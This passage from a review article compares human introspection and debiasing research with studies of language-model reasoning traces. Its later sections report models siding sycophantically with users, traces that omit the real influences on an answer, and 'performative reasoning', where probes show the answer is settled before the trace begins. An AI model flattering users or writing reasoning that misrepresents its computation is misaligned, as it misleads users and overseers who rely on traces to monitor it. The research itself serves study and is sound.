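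The standard model of such choices gives each home a value by multiplying each attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ might be the size of the home and w₁ how much the person cares about size. The researchers estimated the weights that best fit each person's choices. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute or giving every relevant attribute the same weight. Only 40 percent of people used the full method. After the last choice, people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and which shortcuts they had used.

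The weights people reported correlated with the estimated weights at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two samples that chose between homes, and at 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about their method, with between 35 and 47 percent correctly reporting which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

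Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard by comparing the choosers' accuracy with that of observers. They showed each observer all the choices one person had made and paid the observer for accurately estimating that person's weights. Observers reached an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the choosers. The choosers' advantage suggests introspection, although people may also know things about themselves that observers don't, such as that they have always hated small rooms. Observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and other respects did no better than those who didn't.

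The results surprised experts too. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

The experiment made accurate reporting easier than it usually is. The instructions told people from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed every attribute in the model, so people only had to say how much each one had mattered. To report accurately in the stocking experiment, people would have had to think of position themselves and believe that it could matter. Someone could therefore report all nine weights accurately without noticing their own preference for whichever home appeared on the right. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained why.

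A student thesis on food choices suggests, by contrast, that people know little about what drives their choices. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, barely more than the 11.1 percent expected from guessing. But with only 27 choices per person, Farber's estimates of what mattered are likely to be much less precise than those based on 100 choices, so some people may have ranked the attributes correctly and still been counted as wrong.

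### Thinking aloud and explaining

Some false reports may result from how and when researchers ask. Ericsson and Simon argue that psychologists had lumped together two very different kinds of report. In one, people think aloud, saying whatever is on their minds while they work on a task. In the other, people explain or describe what they are doing or have done, which often requires information they weren't attending to.

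Their theory is that people can report what is in short-term memory, the small amount of information they are attending to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to remember 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can say it aloud without any extra reasoning. Turning a mental image into words takes more time but shouldn't change the course of the thinking. Giving a reason for each step could change it, because people may have to work out a reason they would not otherwise have thought of.

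Experiments support the distinction. In one that Ericsson and Simon review, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50 percent longer. In another, people practiced the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move later did better on a harder version. Having to explain their moves had made them plan more, so their explanations described thinking that the instructions had partly created.

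Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) by combining 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (the average correlation was −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better than people who worked in silence. Both procedures tended to slow people down. Some results differ from these averages. The students who analyzed their reasons for liking a jam made worse judgments, and Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a test of reasoning with patterns.

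These comparisons show that thinking aloud seldom changes how well people do, but they don't show that what people say is true or complete. Other studies compare people's words with their actions. In one that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule before sorting each card and broke it on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Their words predicted what they did, though they may have followed the rule partly because they had just said it.

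People who think aloud also leave things out. They tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult, and they can't report steps that practice has made automatic. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, warned that a think-aloud record is reliable "only for what it positively contains". Something a person doesn't mention may still have influenced them.

Ericsson and Simon use the same theory to reinterpret Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. They argue that many of the questions were about information that had never been in people's short-term memory, or came too late for people to retrieve it easily. People could also answer some of the questions with a reasonable guess, which takes less effort than searching their memory. Maier's cord problem fits this account, since everyone who described solving it in more than one step did mention the hint.

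The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached, which is what Ericsson and Simon expect people to report well. Both theories predict that people won't notice how a stocking's position affects whether they choose it. They differ mainly over whether to treat that failure as typical of people's explanations or as the result of asking for something people never knew.

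### Where a model's trace fits

A reasoning model's trace is more like thinking aloud than like explaining afterwards. The model writes it while working out the answer, and it often contains intermediate results, such as "2b = 0.10" in the bat-and-ball problem. If a user later asks why the model gave that answer, the reply is closer to the explanations Nisbett and Wilson studied. The model generates new text and can produce a plausible reason from general knowledge, as an observer can for another person's choice.

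A model's trace is only partly like thinking aloud, however. Thinking aloud hardly changes people's performance, because they put into words thoughts they would also have had in silence. This finding can't be applied to traces, because a model uses its trace as working memory and might reach a different answer, or none, without it.

A trace can also mix the two kinds of report that Ericsson and Simon distinguish. After working out that the ball costs 5 cents, a model may add that it rejected 10 cents because the price difference would be too small. Although that sentence comes before the final answer, it is an explanation and may be inaccurate, because the model may have settled on 5 cents without considering 10.

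Duncker's warning about omissions also applies to reasoning traces, since much of a model's computation never appears in them. A hint in the user's question may have determined the answer even if the trace doesn't mention it.

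## Whether bias can be removed by warnings, incentives or training

People who can't tell what influenced an answer will find it hard to act on a warning about bias. In experiments, general instructions to think harder have mostly had little effect, even when a month's income was at stake. Briefly explaining one type of problem works much better, though mainly on that type of problem. The most dependable method is to keep people from seeing the biasing information, so that they don't have to correct for it.

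### Warnings and the bias blind spot

A warning about bias helps only people who think it applies to them. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less prone to biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travelers at an airport. Some people who had rated themselves better than average then read how the tendency to rate oneself too favorably could have affected their ratings, and still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In another study, people thought a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result was biased, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving one.

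In a later review, Pronin (2007) traces the blind spot to two causes. People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, but bias mostly works outside awareness, so they find no sign of it. They also assume that they see things as they are, which implies that anyone who disagrees is biased.

In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported that people of high cognitive ability had bias blind spots at least as large as other people's. That result is hard to interpret because, as The Skeptic's Dictionary notes from their paper, cognitively sophisticated people show less of most biases, so an able person who claims to be less biased than average may be right. But West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot did no better on the classic bias tasks, so even people who accept that they are biased don't seem to avoid the errors.

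Warnings help more when they are specific. In Meyer and Frederick's bat-and-ball experiments, telling people that 10 cents was wrong helped more than warning them that many people miss the problem.

### Paying people to get it right

If people make these errors because they don't make the effort to think, a large enough reward should prevent the errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students could earn about $1.30 for a correct answer, a normal bonus for such experiments, and others could earn about $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

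The problems included the bat and ball, Wason's selection task, and estimates that people tend to pull toward an irrelevant number they have just seen. Others tested whether people neglect base rates. In one, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. Students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer:

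probability = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Most people give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the cancer is.

The large bonus made students spend about 40 percent longer on the problems, but they improved only on the two items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, and by a small amount, about 0.2 standard deviations. On every other task, their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of students offered the normal bonus. Between 40 and 90 percent of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. Small benefits remain possible, since the data rule out only gains larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. The 68 researchers and students who forecast the results had expected much larger improvements, on average 25 percent with the normal bonus and another 25 percent with the large one.

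Enke and colleagues suggest that money can get people to look past their first intuition, but that on harder problems they then don't know how to proceed. How the experimenters presented a problem mattered more than the payment. Across all payment levels, people gave the right answer 14 percent of the time on a selection task about colored cards, and 57 percent of the time on a version with the same logic about which customers in a bar might be drinking under age. For base rates, replacing percentages with counts of women and adding a diagram raised the share of approximately correct answers from 11 to 26 percent. Redesigning the question may therefore improve answers more than paying people does, though people who solve the easier version haven't necessarily learned to solve the harder one.

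### Slowing down and considering the opposite

Doctors are often told to slow down to avoid diagnostic errors. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues had trainee doctors in Canada diagnose 20 cases on a computer. They told 96 of them to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and the quick group 69, but they were almost equally accurate, at 45.0 and 44.5 percent. The two groups took part in different years, so a difference in ability could have hidden a benefit from the extra time. But extra time may not help a doctor who doesn't know a disease well enough to recognize it.

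Advice can work better when it tells people what to think about. *Considering the Opposite* (1984), by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally find more fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Asking them to be as objective as possible did not prevent this. Other participants were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They did not favor the study that supported their side.

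The question works because it prompts people to make a comparison they would not have made by themselves. Trouche and colleagues did something similar when they tricked people into judging their own arguments as if someone else had made them. The method suits questions with two sides. It would help less with the bat-and-ball problem, because people can know that the answer isn't 10 cents without knowing what it is.

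### Explaining the problem

A more direct approach is to show people where they went wrong. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) did this with a short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem. They told people that the answer is 5 cents and that many people think it is 10, then showed that 10 cents would bring the total to $1.20. They used no algebra and gave no shortcut such as "halve your first answer". In a preliminary study of 104 people who didn't already know the answer, 21 percent solved the original problem. After one explanation, 68 percent solved a new version about a banana and an apple, with different prices. That gain of 47 percentage points is at least twice what Meyer and Frederick achieved by telling people that 10 cents was wrong.

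The explanation may have made people better at correcting the lure after thinking of it, or it may have made the right answer come to mind at once. Boissin and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by using the two-response design before and after training, with eight seconds for the hurried answer. Between the two tests, the trained group worked through two problems with explanations in the first experiment and three in the second. The control group solved the same problems without explanations.

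The table shows the percentage of right answers on problems with lures. It includes a later French study that used three types of problem.

| Experiment and group | Hurried answer, before | Hurried answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin, first experiment, trained | 11 | 41 | 14 | 48 |
| Boissin, first experiment, control | 12 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| Boissin, second experiment, trained | 8 | 54 | 15 | 63 |
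| Boissin, second experiment, control | 5 | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| French study, trained | 38 | 83 | 52 | 84 |
| French study, control | 33 | 39 | 43 | 44 |

In the first two experiments, training improved people's hurried answers almost as much as their final ones. After training, people gave the right answer both times on 41 percent of the lure problems in the first experiment and 52 percent in the second. They corrected a wrong hurried answer on only 8 percent and 10 percent. In both experiments, about 84 percent of the right final answers had been right when hurried, so the training mainly changed people's hurried answers.

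Deliberation still played a part. People had unlimited time to read the explanations, and many corrected at least one wrong answer before they began to give the right answer immediately. Boissin and colleagues argue that nobody can learn algebra from scratch in five minutes, so the explanations must have shown people how to use something they already knew from school. If so, explanations should help less with problems when people lack the relevant background knowledge.

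After training, 44 percent of the trained group in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second still got most problems wrong. Even unsuccessful training may have made people doubt their errors. In the second experiment, people were less confident in wrong hurried answers to lure problems than in right answers to control problems, by about 5 points before training and 30 points after. The first experiment showed a smaller change in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

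Another possibility is that people had merely learned to halve whatever number came to mind. If they had done so blindly, they would have failed the control problems without a lure, yet they continued to get about 95 percent of those right. The second experiment also included a problem about a bat and two balls that cost $2.60 in total, where the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. If x is the price of one ball:

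2x + (2x + 2.00) = 2.60

4x = 0.60

x = 0.15

The lure is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30 cents, which is also wrong. On these problems, the share of hurried answers that were correct rose by 23 percentage points in the trained group and 6 in the control group. Someone could still reach the correct answer, 15 cents, by halving the 60 cents and then dividing by the number of balls, but knowing to do that requires understanding much of the problem.

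A few minutes of training still had an effect two months later, when 34 of the 47 people trained in the second experiment returned to solve new problems. Their hurried answers were right 6 percent of the time before training, 58 percent just after it, and 40 percent when they returned. Another round of explanations raised this to 70 percent.

*Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) reports the French study in the table, which compared 70 native French speakers trained on bat-and-ball, base-rate and conjunction problems with 77 people who received no explanations. In a conjunction problem, people read that Kadin studied astronomy and likes science fiction, then choose the most probable description from a list that includes "a longshoreman" and "a longshoreman and a stargazer". Many people choose the second description because stargazing fits Kadin, but it can't be more probable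 than the first, since anyone it describes is also a longshoreman.

Before training, accuracy rose by 14 points between the hurried and the final answer. Afterwards, it rose by only 1 point, because few first answers were still wrong. People continued to get about 90 percent of the control problems right, so they had not started to reject whatever came to mind. The participants were unusual, however. They were unpaid volunteers, 92 percent had a university degree, and 95 of the 147 had seen the bat-and-ball problem before. Excluding those 95 did not change the conclusions.

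Practice without explanations achieves much less. In Raoelison and De Neys's experiment with 50 bat-and-ball variants, most people who began with a wrong answer never found the solution. They may also have become more comfortable with their error. At the start, people took about 0.7 seconds longer to settle on a wrong final answer to a lure problem than on a right answer to a control problem, and by the end the difference was about 0.4 seconds. The times varied a lot, so the trend is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people who never learn they are wrong would hesitate less.

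### How far training spreads

Boissin and colleagues also gave people problems that the training had not covered. One asked what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The answer is second, though many people say first. Some were modeled on the widget problem but involved carpenters making chairs, and others required simple arithmetic without a lure. The trained group improved no more than the control group on any of these. Training also fails to transfer between base-rate and conjunction problems, in either direction.

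Training intuition may be inherently limited to the kinds of problems people practice. Boissin and colleagues suggest that practice ties a particular solution to a particular kind of problem, which would leave other intuitions unchanged. They propose giving people a set of short explanations, each for one common error, since each takes less than five minutes. That requires someone to know in advance which errors people will make. People must also recognize the same kind of problem in a contract or a medical report, where it may look nothing like the training examples.

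Training games may have broader effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about three biases. One set of three included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games, which gave people practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 percent at both times. People also improved on types of questions not used in the training.

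These results are compatible with those of Boissin and colleagues. The games helped people with new examples of the biases they taught, just as the bat-and-ball explanation helped people with problems about pens, pencils and a second ball. Neither result shows that people become less biased in general.

People who have just had bias training may do well on a bias test because they know what the researchers are looking for. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019) by hiding their test in a business case that 290 graduate students solved for their courses. The case was modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and its inferior option was tempting to anyone who looked only for supporting evidence. Students who had already played a training game about confirmation bias were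 less likely to choose that option. The course schedule determined whether students trained before or after the case, so the comparison was not fully randomized. Even so, it provides better evidence than a questionnaire would that the training affects decisions when nobody mentions bias.

### Ignoring information and never seeing it

Sometimes a bias comes from a fact that a person should not use, such as a job applicant's race. An employer can try to disregard the fact or arrange never to learn it. Disregarding it requires working out what one would have decided without it, and people are bad at this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reviews research which found that people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, and that neither instructions to overcome the problem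 nor rewards for successfully pretending not to know remove it.

Researchers can check what a language model would have decided without a piece of information by asking the same question in a new conversation that leaves it out. They can't do this with a particular employer, who can't unlearn the information. Christian and Mazor ran this check on two older models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's gender and race to produce 520 versions. They also wrote a blinded version of each decision that mentioned neither.

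The researchers measured how strongly a model favored "yes" over "no" by the logarithm of the odds:

score = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

A difference of 1 between two scores means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows the average distance between each model's score and its score on the blinded version.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
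| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version given later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blinded answers. The first three reduced some of the differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people. The redacted version removed the detectable differences. But a model can treat groups alike and still decide differently than it would have without the information. When told to ignore race and gender, for example, both models leaned more toward "yes" overall. Some of the extra distance may come from the wording, since any added sentence can shift a model's answers.

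Christian and Mazor then let the models see how a copy of themselves had answered the blinded version. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their scores were closer to the blinded scores than when they were given no instruction, and the researchers no longer found significant differences between racial or gender groups.

In that test, the researchers had removed the information themselves. When the models were told to ignore race and gender and could choose whether to consult a copy, GPT-4.1 consulted one in 24 percent of cases and Qwen in 30 percent. When they did, GPT-4.1 left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender a third of the time, and Qwen did so more than three quarters of the time. Blinding also has a drawback if the hidden fact matters to a fair decision, as Christian and Mazor acknowledge.

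They repeated the test with sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. GPT-4.1 and Qwen read both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, with one side labeled as the user's. Both models favored the user's side. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favored the other side, while Qwen still favored the user's. People who try to correct for a bias without knowing its size can overcorrect in the same way.

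Showing a model the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's reduced the bias more than any instruction did, but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it favored the other party. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the models could still see which side was the user's when they made the final decision, so the label may still have swayed them unintentionally. Using the blinded copy's verdict directly could avoid this problem.

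## Whether a model's written reasoning changes its answer

People who answer a question twice mostly keep their first answer, and reasoning models mostly keep the first one they write down. But a model has often written several thousand tokens of reasoning before that answer. This earlier reasoning can greatly raise accuracy on arithmetic and other problems with many steps, but on questions of knowledge or perception it makes little difference and sometimes lowers accuracy.

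### After the first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its trace and keeps writing, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this later reasoning changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. The sets ranged in difficulty from Math500, where the best models score above 95 percent, to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students.

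A separate language model read each trace and marked every line that stated an answer to the problem, or a value one trivial step away from it. Kang and colleagues call these answers candidates, and compared each one with the next to see whether the reasoning between them had changed the answer. A trace on the bat-and-ball problem that gave 10 cents, then 5 cents three times, would contain one correction and two confirmations.

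More than 90 percent of the passages between candidate answers were confirmations, and in most models fewer than 2 percent were corrections. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points from the first candidate answer to the final answer, although the reasoning after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens.

The 2 percent figure makes correction look rarer than it was. Most first candidates were right, which left nothing to correct, and a model that restated its answer five more times added five confirmations. It is more informative to ask how many wrong first candidates a model corrected, and the published accuracies give a minimum for this. Qwen3-8B, which gained the most, was right on 81.2 percent of its first candidates and 84.7 percent of its final answers:

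minimum correction rate = (84.7 − 81.2) / (100 − 81.2) = 19%

The true rate could be higher, because each right answer a model abandoned cancels one correction. Across the eight models, the minimum ranges from 7 to 19 percent. People in the two-response experiments corrected 11 percent of their first errors on syllogisms and 15 percent on base-rate problems.

The gains are small enough that errors in marking the candidates matter. People checked 426 candidates and judged about 6 percent to be wrongly marked. If the marking model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the trace would seem to contain a correction where there was none.

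The models also rechecked their answers more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on Math500 and 3.7 on the harder 2025 AIME problems. An overseer therefore can't infer from repeated checking that a problem was hard.

### What models learn from traces full of checks

Although these checks rarely change an answer, training on them makes models more accurate. Kang and colleagues cut off long traces at different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth, and used them to train two ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, keeping the amount of text in each training set the same. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than models trained on traces with one, despite seeing only half as many problems. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of the improvement, and later corrections accounted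 for only 0.3 points.

Reinforcement learning also mainly improved the models' first answers. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training, first candidate answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reasoning grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Kang and colleagues also tried to teach correction by varying the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. The share made no difference, and a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one only about 4 to 6 percent of the time. They suggest that long training traces help because they show a model several ways to solve the same problem. The result resembles that of the bat-and-ball training, where explanations mainly improved people's hurried answers. But people in that experiment had only eight seconds to answer, while a model can use all of its trace up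 to the first candidate.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off. With reasoning on, 61 percent of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24 percent with it off. Switching it on did not produce more responses that recovered partway through. The paper concludes that the model has in effect solved these problems before the response begins. But a response can be likely to succeed before the model has an answer, just as someone who knows long multiplication will probably get 17 times 258 right but won't know the product until the end.

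### Checks that miss the error

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what the checks contain in two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning, and few addressed why an attempt had gone wrong. After checking, DeepSeek-R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none of its errors and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

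Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself. They cut each trace off after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The models solved 43 of the 62 problems. This shows that they could often find the right answer, but not that they could have noticed the error unaided, because the researchers had selected only wrong answers and the prompt implied that there was an error. People improved for similar reasons when experimenters told them that the ball does not cost 10 cents. Some of the second attempts may also have succeeded without the special instructions.

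In MiniMax-M2, a later model, self-checking was more common in traces that ended in a correct answer, unlike in the earlier models. Most of the checks were still shallow.

Mathematics problems have one right answer, so a model can sometimes tell from a contradiction that it has made a mistake. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more open task. Each model had to write four trick questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying any from the published tests. When a question broke the rules, the model had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again.

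The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 percent. When a retry failed, it had the same fault as the original 85 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent expected by chance because a few kinds of fault were so common. The models' advice to themselves did little to prevent the fault it described. Retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, and reasoning models improved no more than the others. One of them, o4-mini, produced the lily-pad puzzle with a false claim that it was not on the test, then produced it again on the second attempt.

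Other AI models judged the questions, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The eight models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the repeated failures may be less common in newer ones.

### An answer before any reasoning

Models rarely correct their first candidate answer in their traces, which resembles the human result, but that first candidate is not equivalent to a person's hurried answer. The models that Kang and colleagues studied wrote, on average, between 3,800 and 9,500 tokens before their first candidate. A person who writes several pages of algebra before answering has already deliberated. An answer that the model has to give before it writes any trace is a fairer match for intuition.

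Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that models often write out reasoning even when asked for the answer alone. They gave 29 models with publicly available weights school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set. The models wrote more than a few words on 43 percent of the problems, and most of these longer replies contained real steps toward the answer. When explicitly told not to show any working, the models still did so about a third of the time.

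Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced an immediate answer. They wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. The cutoff serves the same purpose as the deadline in the two-response design.

The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model and the most accurate of the 36 that Ariel and colleagues tested. On competition mathematics, step-by-step reasoning seemed to improve its accuracy by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for the answer alone, but the improvement over forced answers was 16 points. The first comparison hid most of the benefit because the model was already reasoning when asked for the answer alone.

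Forcing also has drawbacks, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. But some models offer no simple alternative, because three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models up to GPT-5.5, released in 2026, and uses specially designed prompts and limits on output format to keep them from reasoning in writing.

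### Where a trace helps

How much a trace helps depends heavily on the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without a trace. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B come from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), those for Qwen-7B from *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), those for Gemma 2 9B from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), and those for Qwen-3.5 from *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models understand people in situations involving persuasion.

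| Task | Model | Without a trace | With a trace | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 85 | +76 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Qwen-7B | 16.8 | 84.3 | +67.5 |
| Logical deduction | Gemma 2 9B | 65.4 | 89.6 | +24.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen-7B | 74.1 | 78.7 | +4.6 |
| Spotting anachronisms | Gemma 2 9B | 87.4 | 87.8 | +0.4 |
| School science (ARC) | Qwen-7B | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0 |
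| Judging what someone believes | Qwen-3.5 397B | 80.5 | 79.0 | −1.5 |
| Judging what someone intends | Qwen-3.5 35B | 73.75 | 66.5 | −7.25 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | Qwen-7B | 74.4 | 45.7 | −28.7 |

Written reasoning helps most with mathematics problems because they need intermediate results, which the model can write down. On factual questions, it seldom supplies a fact the model lacks.

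A trace also helps only if the model can carry out the steps. Gemma 2 2B, a smaller version of the model in the table, got 62 percent of the logical deduction problems right with or without a trace. The figure for writing programs is an extreme case. Of the three models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Qwen-7B lost 28.7 points on this task, while the other two gained 9.1 and 23.2.

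Most models in the table are small, and problems that are hard for them may be easy for a stronger model. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gained 76 points, but Qwen4-Max gained only 6.1, even over forced answers, because it could solve most of the problems immediately.

An earlier result with puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem suggests the same. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), researchers asked ChatGPT models for the shortest possible answer to problems modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The models did better with written reasoning but solved a large majority of the problems without it. The paper attributes this to well-developed intuition, much as psychologists do when people give the right answer in three seconds. The models' training text may also have contained many such puzzles.

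### Where a trace lowers accuracy

Putting thoughts into words made the jam tasters' judgments worse. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether deliberation also harms models on tasks where it harms people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of these tasks, artificial grammar learning. Participants see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People who rely on an implicit sense of the pattern tend to be more accurate than people who reason about it explicitly. The models' accuracy also fell when they reasoned in writing.

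Later studies found that reasoning hurt performance on other tasks, mostly in newer models. In *PerSo*, reasoning made all three tested sizes of Qwen-3.5 slightly worse at judging what people believe, but it helped with emotions. The paper attributes this to people tending to state their beliefs openly and only hint at their emotions, which leaves more to work out. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B on similar tasks. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that reasoning helps little, and sometimes hurts, when models have to perceive what is in an image.

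*BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense. Extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant, where the literal reading is wrong and thinking further can reveal this. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where it sometimes led the model from a right first answer to a wrong one.

Long reasoning may accompany errors without causing them, because models write more when a question is hard. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers some evidence that it does cause them. On questions about what other people know or believe, longer traces went with more failures, and limiting the length of traces reduced the failures. The models often worked backward from the answer options, looking for a way to justify one. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reach a conclusion before comparing it with the options.

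It is unclear how common such harm is. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer, but the researchers built these tasks to find such failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) likewise found limited evidence that reasoning on simple questions makes Qwen3 models less accurate. The main drawback was a longer wait for users.

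### When the answer settles

Comparing a model's answers with and without a reasoning trace shows whether the reasoning mattered, but not which part of it. To find out when the model reaches its answer, researchers can cut the trace off partway through and make the model answer immediately. If the answer matches the one it gives after the full trace, the model did not need the rest of the trace to reach that answer.

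Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. A probe doesn't interrupt the model, so researchers can use it to track the predicted answer token by token. On some tasks, a probe can predict the final answer before the trace begins.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared the results with those of a monitor, another language model that read the trace so far and reported which answer, if any, the trace had reached. The questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

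On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the monitor could not identify that answer until later. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what "New World Order" once meant. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 percent before the trace began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the trace went on.

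They summarize the contrast by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. These figures compare rates of improvement, so 0.417 doesn't mean that the probe was 41.7 points more accurate. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227, which suggests that its text lagged behind its answers on hard questions too.

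Boppana and colleagues compared five models in the DeepSeek-R1 family on MMLU, from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The largest had usually settled on an answer near the start of the trace, while the smallest started near chance and improved mainly in the second half. The three in between hardly differed from one another. A larger model can probably answer more of the questions without having to work them out.

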